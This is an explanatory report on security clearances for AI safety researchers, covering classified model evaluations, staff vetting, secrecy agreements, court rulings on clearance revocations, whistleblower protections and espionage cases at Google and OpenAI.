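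This arrangement requires some OpenAI staff to hold clearances. If an officer types classified material into a model, the conversation is classified too, so OpenAI's ordinary safety team cannot review it when a filter flags it. Only someone with a clearance and a need to know can decide whether the filter was right. OpenAI's ability to enforce its limits therefore depends partly on these reviewers, and it has not disclosed how many there are.

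Cleared staff may have little power over what the military does. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems* reported that Altman told employees, "You don't get to weigh in on that", at a staff meeting a few days after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. He also said the company would keep the right to design its own safety protocols. A cleared researcher could therefore improve a safety filter but probably could not stop a military operation.

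In June the White House directed national security agencies, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A researcher who wanted to tighten a filter after seeing it fail might therefore need the government's consent. Whether this applies to OpenAI depends on its contract. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum guides the government's negotiators, but the result depends on the contract they write.

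### When only part of a safety team is cleared

OpenAI is advertising for a *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead*, a post it created in response to the government's new classified tests. The lead will manage relations with the agencies and work with technical leads in Safety Systems and Security, who will often design and run the evaluations and interpret the results. OpenAI is looking for someone with a Top Secret clearance and SCI access, but it doesn't state in the advertisement whether the technical leads have clearances.

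If the people who could fix a model lack clearances, a cleared go-between may learn that it failed a classified test and be unable to tell them why. This is an inference from the access rules, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported such a case. The harm would depend on how much detail officials could release. If they could say that the model is better at a kind of attack than the company's tests suggest, the uncleared team would at least know to look again. With only a pass or fail result, the team would have to guess what to fix and might weaken the model's ordinary abilities in the wrong place.

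Dependence on a few people is partly documented. OpenAI's job advertisement *Head of Government Cyber Integration* describes a single post whose holder advises on sensitive testing with the NSA, CISA, the military's Cyber Command, CAISI, allied governments and outside evaluators, and chairs the group that coordinates OpenAI's government cyber work. The advertisement shows that OpenAI concentrates this work in one job, but not that any test has been delayed because the holder was away.

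A company with few cleared researchers may often have nobody available to read a new classified result. If three cleared researchers each cover one subject, such as cyber, biological or nuclear risks, and each is away or busy with other work one day in five, at least one subject has no available reader on about 49 percent of days. With two cleared people for each subject, this falls to about 12 percent. If one of the original three resigns and the company replaces her with someone uncleared, her subject could go uncovered for 243 days, the average time a Top Secret application takes.

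Anthropic and OpenAI now both employ staff to get others cleared. Anthropic advertised for someone to add and remove employees on classified contracts and to handle each clearance from start to finish. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* would manage a "high-volume" queue of cases, some of them ageing, make improvements to reduce the backlog, and guide employees through "sensitive and sometimes frustrating processes". The listing is good evidence that clearances have become a steady administrative load, but it does not give waiting times or show how many cases involve safety researchers. OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* would also run secure facilities for SCI and for special access programmes, which restrict information more tightly than an ordinary Top Secret clearance. Applicants for that job must already have passed a polygraph.

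The best documented of these effects is that companies hire people who hold or can get a clearance. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* posting is for engineers who embed with government customers. A job-board copy, titled *Forward Deployed Engineer*, requires an active Top Secret clearance with SCI access or its equivalent and offers no H-1B sponsorship. Anthropic wanted a national security policy lead who held or had held such a clearance, and it treated a clearance as an advantage for a government compliance job.

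These jobs all deal with government, so the requirement is unsurprising. OpenAI's *Security Researcher, Trusted Computing and Cryptography* is closer to research. Applicants do not need a clearance but must be eligible for sponsorship, which probably rules out green-card holders and other non-citizens. None of the advertisements is for someone who studies how models behave. If more safety tests became classified, the preference would probably spread to such jobs, because a manager with one vacancy and a classified project has an obvious reason to choose the applicant who can work on it.

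### Who left over the Pentagon agreement

A clearance requirement also affects people who could get clearance but object to the work. The best-known evidence is a Wall Street Journal report, republished in the Indian newspaper Mint, that at least two senior OpenAI employees resigned soon after the Pentagon agreement and cited values or principles. Their reasons were quite different.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware in OpenAI's robotics division, said she was leaving over the contract. She accepted that AI had a role in national security, but wrote that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

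Max Schwarzer, a vice-president of research, resigned a few days before her to join Anthropic. He wrote that many people he trusted had moved there, praised its talent and values, and said he wanted to return to hands-on research. The parts of his post that the newspaper quotes do not mention the Pentagon. His praise for Anthropic's values came days after the deal and may have been a comment on it, but that is a guess. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company recognised that people had strong views and would continue to discuss them with employees.

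Neither of the two people who left OpenAI complained about clearances, background checks or secrecy, and neither was described as a safety researcher. Two departures are also few for a company that competes so hard for staff. Dario Amodei claimed that OpenAI had lost "several dozen" people to Meta's recruiting campaign the previous summer, though he runs a rival company and had reason to stress the number. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in early February, before OpenAI's deal. He wanted to study poetry, and the Journal linked his decision partly to a change in Anthropic's safety policy.

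Besides the resignations, thirty-seven employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. People who share these objections but stay in their jobs are unlikely to volunteer for clearances that would put them to work on military deployments. If so, the cleared members of a safety team would tend to be more comfortable with military uses than the team as a whole, and only they could see those uses. Nobody has published data that could confirm this.

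### The vetting help in NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11, which also calls for the expert reserve, on 5 June 2026. The memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, joint testing and "assisting with personnel vetting". *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, stresses that the effort is voluntary.

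Government help with vetting would inform a company's own decisions about who may handle its models. For example, the government might know that a foreign intelligence service had approached an employee, which a company cannot easily find out for itself. This help would be separate from a security clearance, and passing such a check would not give an employee access to classified information.

The 120 days ended on 3 October, and no agency appears to have announced a vetting scheme under the memorandum since then. Later that month, after the first meeting of his Super Intelligence Force, Jay Clayton told CNBC that AI companies had to guard against commercial and state espionage. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* lists the Force's committees, which cover incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement but not vetting.

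The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because agencies could help a few companies privately. They could also have met the deadline without offering help with vetting, which the memorandum lists only as something the partnerships may include.

Demand for some kind of check has grown. After an OpenAI engineer was arrested in October, accused of planting a recording device, the campaign group Humans First warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. The engineer is a Saudi citizen, but an export rule limited to foreign persons would not have covered him because he is also a US permanent resident.

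### The labs' own checks and the limits on them

Just Security recommends that labs match the depth of a check to the harm an employee could do, as the government does when it investigates people for different jobs. The labs have not published how they vet researchers now. The right-hand column below is an estimate of where safety staff would fall.

| Employee's access | Proposed check | Safety staff probably affected |
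|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government watch lists | Policy staff and researchers who use public models |
| Unreleased models, or tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers | Review of the person's contacts with certain countries | Most testers |
| Raw model weights, or the ability to switch off safeguards | A more rigorous review, which could borrow from the government's clearance criteria and include a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting | Engineers who prepare models without safeguards for testing |

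Screeners review contacts using a test adapted from the arms-export rules. They look for regular travel to the countries concerned, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. They give conduct more weight than nationality, so a British researcher with a business partner in Beijing might get more questions than a Chinese researcher who had cut her ties there.

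Safety testers would face closer checks than many of their colleagues under this scheme. Someone who tests an unreleased model for biological dangers would have to account for their foreign friends and travel, while someone who improves a public chatbot's spelling might need only a status check. The closer checks reflect the greater risk of the work, but they could make safety testing less attractive to researchers with family abroad.

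AI companies are hiring people who could run a staff vetting system. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI was seeking a security investigator with counter-intelligence skills. Anthropic has added a former CIA deputy director and a former NSA cybersecurity director to its national security advisory council. Most salaries for security specialists at AI companies range from $200,000 to about $500,000. This hiring shows that the companies worry about spies, but not whether or how they have changed the checks on their researchers.

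California law limits how secretly AI companies can vet their staff. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in the state, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies to employers that pay an outside firm for a background report. If a lab hires a firm to look into a researcher's foreign ties, it must tell her in writing what the inquiry covers, get her written permission and let her ask for a copy of the report.

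Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counter-intelligence assessment of herself. A foreign agent could learn from the assessment what investigators had found and which of her contacts they had missed. But the Act does not stop a lab from asking about foreign ties or refusing access because of the answers. A lab might avoid some of these duties by having its own staff do the research, but other state privacy rules could still apply.

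The right to a copy also protects people from mistakes, because a researcher who cannot see a private report has little chance of correcting it. The report might confuse them with someone who has the same name, or treat a routine conference trip as a tie to a foreign government.

Just Security suggests the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override California's procedures for a narrow set of sensitive jobs. Either change would make it easier to check for foreign influence, but a researcher who lost access might never learn why. The risk would be greatest for people with relatives or colleagues in China, who are more likely to have innocent contacts that look suspicious. If Congress overrode the state rules, it could reduce that risk by requiring someone outside the lab to review any refusal.

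## What cleared people may say, and how a clearance can be withdrawn

A researcher who accepts a clearance can learn things her uncleared colleagues cannot, but she also accepts lifelong limits on what she may say about her work. The government can withdraw her access, and courts rarely review whether it had a good reason. The evidence on these limits and withdrawals comes from court rulings and individual cases, few of which involve AI.

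### The secrecy agreement

Everyone who receives a clearance signs Standard Form 312, which applies while the person has access "and at all times thereafter". Signers promise never to give classified information to anyone not authorised to have it. If they are unsure whether something is classified, they must ask an official before mentioning it. Signers who break the agreement can lose their clearance and any money they earned from the disclosure, and may face prosecution.

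The form does not require her to submit everything she writes for government review. Prepublication review comes mainly with SCI access, which has its own agreement, Form 4414. That agreement requires her to submit any manuscript that contains SCI or describes the activities that produce it, and to wait for written permission before showing the manuscript to others. The agency is supposed to answer within 30 working days, about six weeks, but no government-wide figures show how often agencies meet that limit. Frontier labs sometimes release new models weeks apart, so even an on-time review of a paper on one model could end after the next model is out.

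A researcher with only a Secret clearance may need permission too. The industrial security regulation, NISPOM, bars contractors from publishing even unclassified information about a classified contract without the contracting agency's approval. If a lab tests its model under such a contract, the agency can decide whether the lab's staff may describe the test at a conference.

Frank Snepp, a former CIA analyst, published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without submitting it for review, although he had agreed not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he had broken a duty of trust and awarded the book's profits to the government. According to the opinion, he had already received about $60,000 in advances. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Snepp v. United States*, states that the book contained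 only unclassified information and criticises the Court for not facing the free-speech question directly. An author who has made such an agreement can therefore lose her earnings for skipping the review even if she reveals no secrets.

In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), former officials challenged the review system in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit. According to Justia's *Civil Rights Opinion Summaries*, they argued that agencies did not tell authors clearly what to submit and that officials had sweeping power to suppress speech. The court dismissed the suit, finding that the rules were a reasonable way to protect sensitive information and were clear enough about what authors must submit and what reviewers may remove.

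The ruling leaves authors some protection. Reviewers may delete classified information but not criticism, and an author can still ask a judge to examine a particular deletion. For a safety researcher, the harder problem is probably knowing what she may publish. Suppose she has seen the classified threshold at which a model's hacking ability counts as dangerous, and she wants to write that the public tests are too easy. She may have reached that view from published results alone, but she can no longer be sure she could prove it, and she may decide to write about something else.

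### What courts will review

The leading case on refusals and withdrawals is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). A worker at a naval facility lost his job because the Navy refused him a clearance over his criminal record. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Supreme Court held that the Board could not decide whether the Navy was right to refuse the clearance. According to National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors*, the Court saw a clearance decision as a prediction about whether someone might give away secrets, and left that prediction to the agency's experts unless Congress clearly provides otherwise.

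Later courts have read *Egan* as limiting their own powers. In *Mowery* (2022), the CIA stopped processing a man for a post after a psychological evaluation, and he alleged religious discrimination. The CIA said it had not formally denied him a clearance, but the Fourth Circuit still dismissed his case because it could not decide his claim without reviewing the evaluation's assessment of his reliability and judgment.

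The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, distinguishes the judgment about a person from the method used to reach it. *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, reviews the main cases, and the table below applies them to a researcher.

| Her complaint | Will a court in Washington hear it? | Case |
|---|---|---|
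| Officials misjudged how much of a risk she was | No | *Egan* (1988) |
| Officials assessed her individually, but their reasons violated her right to free speech | No | *Lee* (2024) |
| The vetting questions violated her constitutional rights | Yes | *Greenberg* (1993) |
| A colleague set off the review with a report he knew to be false, as an act of discrimination | Yes | *Rattigan* (2012) |
| Officials took her clearance without assessing her at all | Yes, but an appeal is undecided | *Zaid* (2025) |

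If a court rules for her on one of the last three complaints, it can order the government to stop using an unlawful method, but it does not decide whether she should have a clearance. The government may then assess her properly and still refuse.

Under presidential orders, an agency that wants to withdraw a contractor employee's clearance must normally give her written reasons, let her respond in person and let her question witnesses against her. Defense Department rules add a hearing and the right to a lawyer. If she loses the clearance, her employer can reassign or dismiss her, whatever the reason for the loss.

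### Krebs and his colleagues

Chris Krebs was the first director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. President Trump dismissed him in November 2020 after he said that year's election had been secure. On 9 April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke Krebs's clearance, accusing him of censoring conservative views and of falsely denying that the election was stolen.

The order also suspended, pending a review, the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. It did not accuse the people affected of anything. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later to contest the order on his own.

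A frontier lab might not absorb such an order as easily. If only three researchers are cleared to read the government's results on the lab's models, suspending all three stops that work, even though the rest of the company carries on. The risk is greater if the chief executive loses clearance. A company with a facility clearance must have a cleared senior manager, so the loss could endanger all its classified contracts. National Law Review gives the same warning about company officers in general.

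Neither Krebs nor SentinelOne appears to have sued. The closest rulings concern four law firms, Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. In 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend their employees' clearances, along with other penalties. District judges blocked all four orders, holding that they could hear the firms' complaints because officials had suspended the clearances of whole groups of people without considering anyone individually. If that reasoning survives on appeal, it would probably help cleared staff at an AI company.

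### Zaid's case

The lawyer Mark Zaid had held a clearance for more than two decades and used it to represent government employees in cases involving secrets. One client was the intelligence officer whose complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to his first impeachment, in 2019. On 22 March 2025 Trump directed agencies to revoke the clearances of Zaid and others because their access was "no longer in the national interest". *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (ACLU of the District of Columbia, 2026) lists Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton and New York's attorney general among the others.

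Judge Amir Ali ruled for Zaid on 23 December 2025. The government admitted that it had given him none of the usual process. The judge found that it had revoked his clearance only because of his work for whistleblowers and other opponents of the government. He concluded that Zaid would probably succeed in showing that the revocation violated his rights to free speech and due process and his clients' right to choose their lawyer. The finding on motive is strong evidence that the government has withdrawn a clearance as a penalty, although it is preliminary and the government is appealing.

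Ali barred the government from enforcing the March memorandum against Zaid but left agencies free to revoke his clearance for other reasons through the ordinary process. Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al* reports that the government agreed to obey but left open the possibility that agencies could try again on new grounds. Zaid regained his access in January 2026 after almost ten months, longer than contractors' employees wait on average for a first Top Secret clearance.

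The D.C. Circuit heard the government's appeal on 14 May 2026, together with the law firm cases. Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, told the judges that Zaid had received no notice, investigation or chance to appeal, according to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*. The government's lawyer argued that courts have no role, even if a president revokes a clearance because of someone's race or religion, or because the person refused to pay a $1 million bribe, as Foretek (2026) reported in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*. The lawyer named impeachment, elections and new legislation as the only remedies, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*.

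The court had apparently not ruled by 19 November. That day Paul Clement, who represents the firms, said the government might go to the Supreme Court if it lost, particularly if the appeals judges were divided (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026) reports that the Pentagon withdrew the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, in August. It accused him of telling a news outlet classified details about Air Force One. Kendall, a frequent critic of Trump, denied it and planned to sue with other people who had lost clearances. His case is weaker evidence of retaliation than Zaid's, because the Pentagon gave a security reason and no court has tested it. But it also shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell security motives from retaliation, since the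 Pentagon did not specify which information he had supposedly revealed.

Even if Zaid ultimately wins, an agency could still remove a critic by opening an ordinary review, following every step and relying on something in her file. In AI that would often be easy, because many researchers have relatives, co-authors or former colleagues abroad, and officials must resolve doubts against the applicant. Under *Lee*, a court in Washington could not then ask whether her criticism was the real reason.

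### Penalties for views on AI safety

No public case involves an AI researcher who lost a clearance for speaking about safety. The nearest parallel is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws because it would not allow its AI to be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic said the Pentagon was punishing it for its views.

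In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said it was reasonable to fear that over-restricted models might shut down during a military operation (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic is considering asking the full court to review the decision.

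Both courts examined the government's reasons. A judge generally cannot do that when an agency withdraws a person's clearance after assessing her individually, so a cleared researcher who objected to the same military uses would have less protection than her employer had.

Courts can still make agencies follow their own rules. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit stopped the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence from dismissing officers who had worked on diversity programmes, because the agencies had denied them the chance to appeal or seek reassignment. Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* notes that the officers did not claim a right to keep their jobs. The case involved dismissals, not clearances, but it points to the same kind of protection, a right to proper procedure rather than to a particular result.

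### Reporting a danger

If a cleared researcher learns that a model did far worse on a classified safety test than its developer has admitted, she cannot tell a journalist, a university colleague or her own uncleared manager. She can report it to an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing within an agency, or in some cases to Congress.

For people who work for the intelligence agencies, including contractors' employees, the main route for reporting concerns is the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint of "urgent concern" seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not support the complaint, the employee can approach the committees directly, but must first notify the agency and follow its instructions for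 contacting them securely.

The Act defines an urgent concern as a serious problem, abuse or violation of law connected with an intelligence activity. It excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". A report that officials had falsified a test result would probably qualify. A complaint that the threshold for classing a model as dangerous was too high might not, though safety researchers are likely to have disagreements of that kind.

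The Ukraine case shows that this route can work, but also that the Director of National Intelligence can delay a complaint. The inspector general found the Ukraine complaint credible, but the acting director withheld it from Congress after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the definition of an "urgent concern." Congress received it only after the dispute became public.

CAISI's staff normally fall under the general whistleblower law for federal employees. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but if the information is classified, employees may report it only to approved recipients, such as an inspector general.

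Federal law forbids agencies from withdrawing a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report. A researcher who believes this happened to her can appeal within her agency and then ask for a panel of inspectors general to review the case. The panel can recommend that the agency restore her clearance, but the head of the agency makes the final decision. For intelligence agencies' staff and contractors, Congress left enforcement of the wider ban on job retaliation to the president, which is a weak safeguard if the president ordered the retaliation.

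She may also need a lawyer with a clearance. After losing his, Zaid could not see a whistleblower complaint that he had helped a client file, and he turned away new clients. Withdrawing one lawyer's clearance can make reporting harder for people who still have theirs.

Uncleared staff at a frontier lab have different protections. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in their company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and can sue if the company retaliates. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not let anyone pass on classified information, so a cleared employee could use it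 to report what she learned in the company's own tests but not the government's results.

No comparable federal law covers AI companies in general. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its labour committee. It had not become law by the end of the year and does not appear to have done so since. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. They could complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not act in time, go to court for reinstatement and double back pay.

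The bill would do less for cleared staff because it applies to employers. A court could order a lab to rehire a researcher, but the lab could not restore her clearance, and without it she could not do the classified part of her job.

### Whether cleared experts can do more from inside

Supporters of clearing more safety researchers can reply that influence in private may justify silence in public. An outside critic of the NSA's classified hacking tests has to guess what they measure, but a cleared expert can read the questions and tell the officials who make the decisions if a model could pass one by luck. The JASON group of academic scientists has advised the US government on this basis for decades.

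The reply is strong for technical mistakes, which officials usually want to fix. It is weaker when the expert thinks a policy is wrong, because the officials she disagrees with control her access. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954 after opposing a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. But cleared AI experts are scarce, and an agency that removed one might wait months for a replacement. That gives her some bargaining power, at least until the agency has trained others.

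She can also resign and speak in general terms, but the public may not know whom to believe. Joe Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned in March 2026 over the war with Iran and said there was no intelligence that Iran was about to attack. The White House called his claims false and said he had not taken part in the discussions. Outsiders could not see the intelligence, so they could not tell who was right. CBS News' *Joe Kent, ex-Trump counterterrorism chief who resigned over Iran war* reports that the FBI was already investigating him over alleged leaks before he resigned, so the investigation is poor evidence that officials were punishing him for speaking. A tester who resigned over a classified AI result would probably have the same difficulty proving her claims.

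No study has measured how many cleared AI researchers keep quiet. Court cases cannot show this either, because they involve people who spoke out or sued, and someone who decided to say nothing leaves no record. Judges do assume that losing a clearance can deter people from speaking. To prove retaliation, Zaid had to show that the penalty was serious enough to stop a person of "ordinary firmness" from speaking again, and the government did not seem to dispute that losing his clearance met that test. But this legal standard does not establish how many people keep quiet.

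A researcher who publishes less after getting a clearance may be afraid of losing it, or she may be spending her time on work that she isn't allowed to publish. Counting publications would not show which explanation is right.

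## Espionage cases and what vetting would have caught

The delays and secrecy that come with clearances might be worth accepting if vetting kept spies away from the most dangerous AI models. Known cases only partly support that argument. In two recent cases at AI companies, controls on files and rooms would probably have done more than background checks. One of the most damaging spies in the atomic bomb project passed vetting because officials discounted a warning they already had.

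### The argument for clearances

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for tighter security at AI labs in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wants to protect model weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the technical methods behind a new model. A thief who copied the weights, which are one large file, would have the finished model and could get around its safeguards. The methods can be passed on in a short conversation. Aschenbrenner estimated that these methods would be worth at least a tenfold increase in computing power to China, and complained that thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets with almost no background checks.

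He also gives a safety reason. If the United States is a year or two ahead, its labs have time to make very powerful systems safe, but a lead of a month or two forces them to rush. A security measure that slows a lab by 10 percent puts it at a disadvantage to its rivals, so no company wants to adopt it alone. He thinks the country would gain if every lab accepted the delay.

Aschenbrenner argues that only the government can protect the labs against a determined foreign state, because it can vet people intensively, imprison those who leak and use what its intelligence agencies know. He would put all research staff in SCIFs, secure rooms for sensitive compartmented information, with clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal a lab's weights even after a private crash programme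 on security, and that it would take something like a government project to cut the chance below 10 percent.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has a way in. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which takes no side on whether the government should run such a project, reports a finding by the research organisation RAND that stopping states from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests that a government project would need more protection than most SCIFs provide, including its own servers with no outside connection. According to ClearanceJobs, the Intelligence Authorization Act calls for an "AI Security Playbook" that covers model weights,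 insider threats and clearance decisions.

The argument is strong on the value of what a thief could take but weaker on who needs a clearance. Aschenbrenner says probably only "dozens" of people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough. Vetting only those people would exclude few safety researchers, but putting all research staff in SCIFs could exclude a third or more of them.

Most of his examples of what foreign states can do are also hacks, such as breaking into phones or slipping malicious code into software updates, which vetting employees does not prevent. One was the theft of 22 million clearance files from the US government. A foreign service with such files can look up an American's debts and foreign relatives, so vetting more AI researchers would also create more records worth stealing.

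### The dispute over the national laboratories

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories do nuclear weapons work and AI research, and senators have been trying to keep Chinese citizens out of them. At the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources hearing *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), Senator Tom Cotton said that one in five of the laboratories' 40,000 foreign visitors in a year was Chinese or Russian. The year before, the Senate Intelligence Committee had voted 17–0 for a bill to bar citizens of several hostile countries from the laboratories while allowing waivers, but opposition from the energy committee's then chairman kept it out of the annual defence bill.

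The best argument for a ban is that Chinese law can force citizens to hand over what they know. A background investigation examines a person's past, so it cannot detect pressure that has not started. Anna Puglisi, the US government's former counterintelligence officer for East Asia, told the hearing that such pressure was immense, but also warned that "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would only help China.

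A government can also apply pressure through relatives, which weakens the case for using citizenship as the cutoff. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai may be as exposed as a green-card holder with parents there. The clearance guidelines handle this better than a ban on non-citizens does, because adjudicators look at each person's family and ties.

Cotton said at the hearing that he was not talking about naturalised citizens or permanent residents. In January 2026 he and ten other Republican senators asked the Energy Secretary to deny Chinese nationals access to any laboratory site, information or technology, in order to protect the Genesis Mission, the government's large AI programme. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the senators' letter cited up to 3,200 approved Chinese nationals, and that they complained this figure left out permanent residents. Their request, as quoted,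 does not exempt permanent residents.

Taken together, the senators' figures of 8,000 Chinese or Russian visitors and 3,200 Chinese visitors imply 4,800 Russian visitors. That is unlikely, so the two counts probably cover different years or kinds of access.

Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the laboratories in the first Trump administration, gave the most specific account of wrongdoing. He said officials had found many people working for China, and that one case involved joint nuclear weapons work. He also described a Chinese national who used a laboratory job to get onto an important quantum project at NIST, though he did not say that this person stole anything. Until Dabbar changed the policy, researchers could legally work for China and a national laboratory at the same time. Banning second employers would address that problem without excluding anyone by nationality.

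Geraldine Richmond, who held a similar post under President Biden, preferred to screen individuals and tighten controls on the most sensitive subjects. She said she had recently received a letter offering her $40,000 for an hour's work. She is an American who had held a clearance, so recruiters evidently approach citizens too.

### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a US permanent resident in 2021. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to his personal cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* He copied more than 1,000 files, according to the 2025 indictment. During that time he was also involved in one Chinese technology company and founding another, and he didn't tell Google about either. Mint's *500 secret AI files and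 a China startup* reports that an intern used Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said he had acted for China's benefit. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. The case is good evidence that an insider can take a frontier lab's secrets but not that the Chinese state had an agent there.

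A rule limiting access to citizens would have stopped him. An export rule like the one in June 2026 would not have, because he was already a permanent resident when the thefts began. Cotton's 2025 position would have exempted him for the same reason.

A background investigation would probably not have foreseen Linwei Ding's thefts from Google, because his Chinese ventures were still three years away when the company hired him. Investigators might have refused him a clearance because of ties to China, but not because of anything he had done. Continuous vetting relies mainly on American records, which might not have shown a start-up in China. Cleared employees must report foreign travel and outside work, so Ding would have had to lie to the government as well as to Google, which might have deterred him.

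Monitoring would have had the best chance of catching Ding. Google could have blocked uploads to personal accounts, or checked whether an employee whose badge was used in California was logged in from China. Ding still had access in December 2023, when he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. The thefts were "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, so he would not have been hard to catch. His lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a large number of Google staff and contractors, as Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports. The jury still convicted him, but if his lawyers were right about access, a need-to-know rule would have reduced what he could take.

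Ding's sentence gives some support to Aschenbrenner's point about imprisonment. The sentencing guidelines suggested no more than six months, and Chhabria gave him a day less than a year. Crimes involving classified secrets carry much heavier penalties. But that deterrent comes from classifying the information, and it would work on an employee whether or not anyone had investigated her past.

### The recording device at OpenAI

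On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a small recording device behind a television in a San Francisco conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi citizen, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on his guilt.

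Prosecutors allege that Alfozan asked an internal tool where leaders held their meetings, and that someone used an AI chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a hidden recorder. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that staff found an unattended bag containing his wallet and a similar device. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

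Officials first presented the case as a national security matter, and Jay Clayton cited it as a sign of how far people would go to overtake American AI, according to Asianet Newsable. In November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'* reports that a judge then ordered his release on a $1 million bond. At that hearing a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. His lawyer expects most of these concerns to prove unfounded. The case is currently weak evidence of foreign spying at AI labs, though a trial could change that.

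If the allegations are true, a citizenship rule would have kept Alfozan off any work that required a clearance, but perhaps not for long. He had been a permanent resident since 2020, and his lawyers said he was about to become a citizen.

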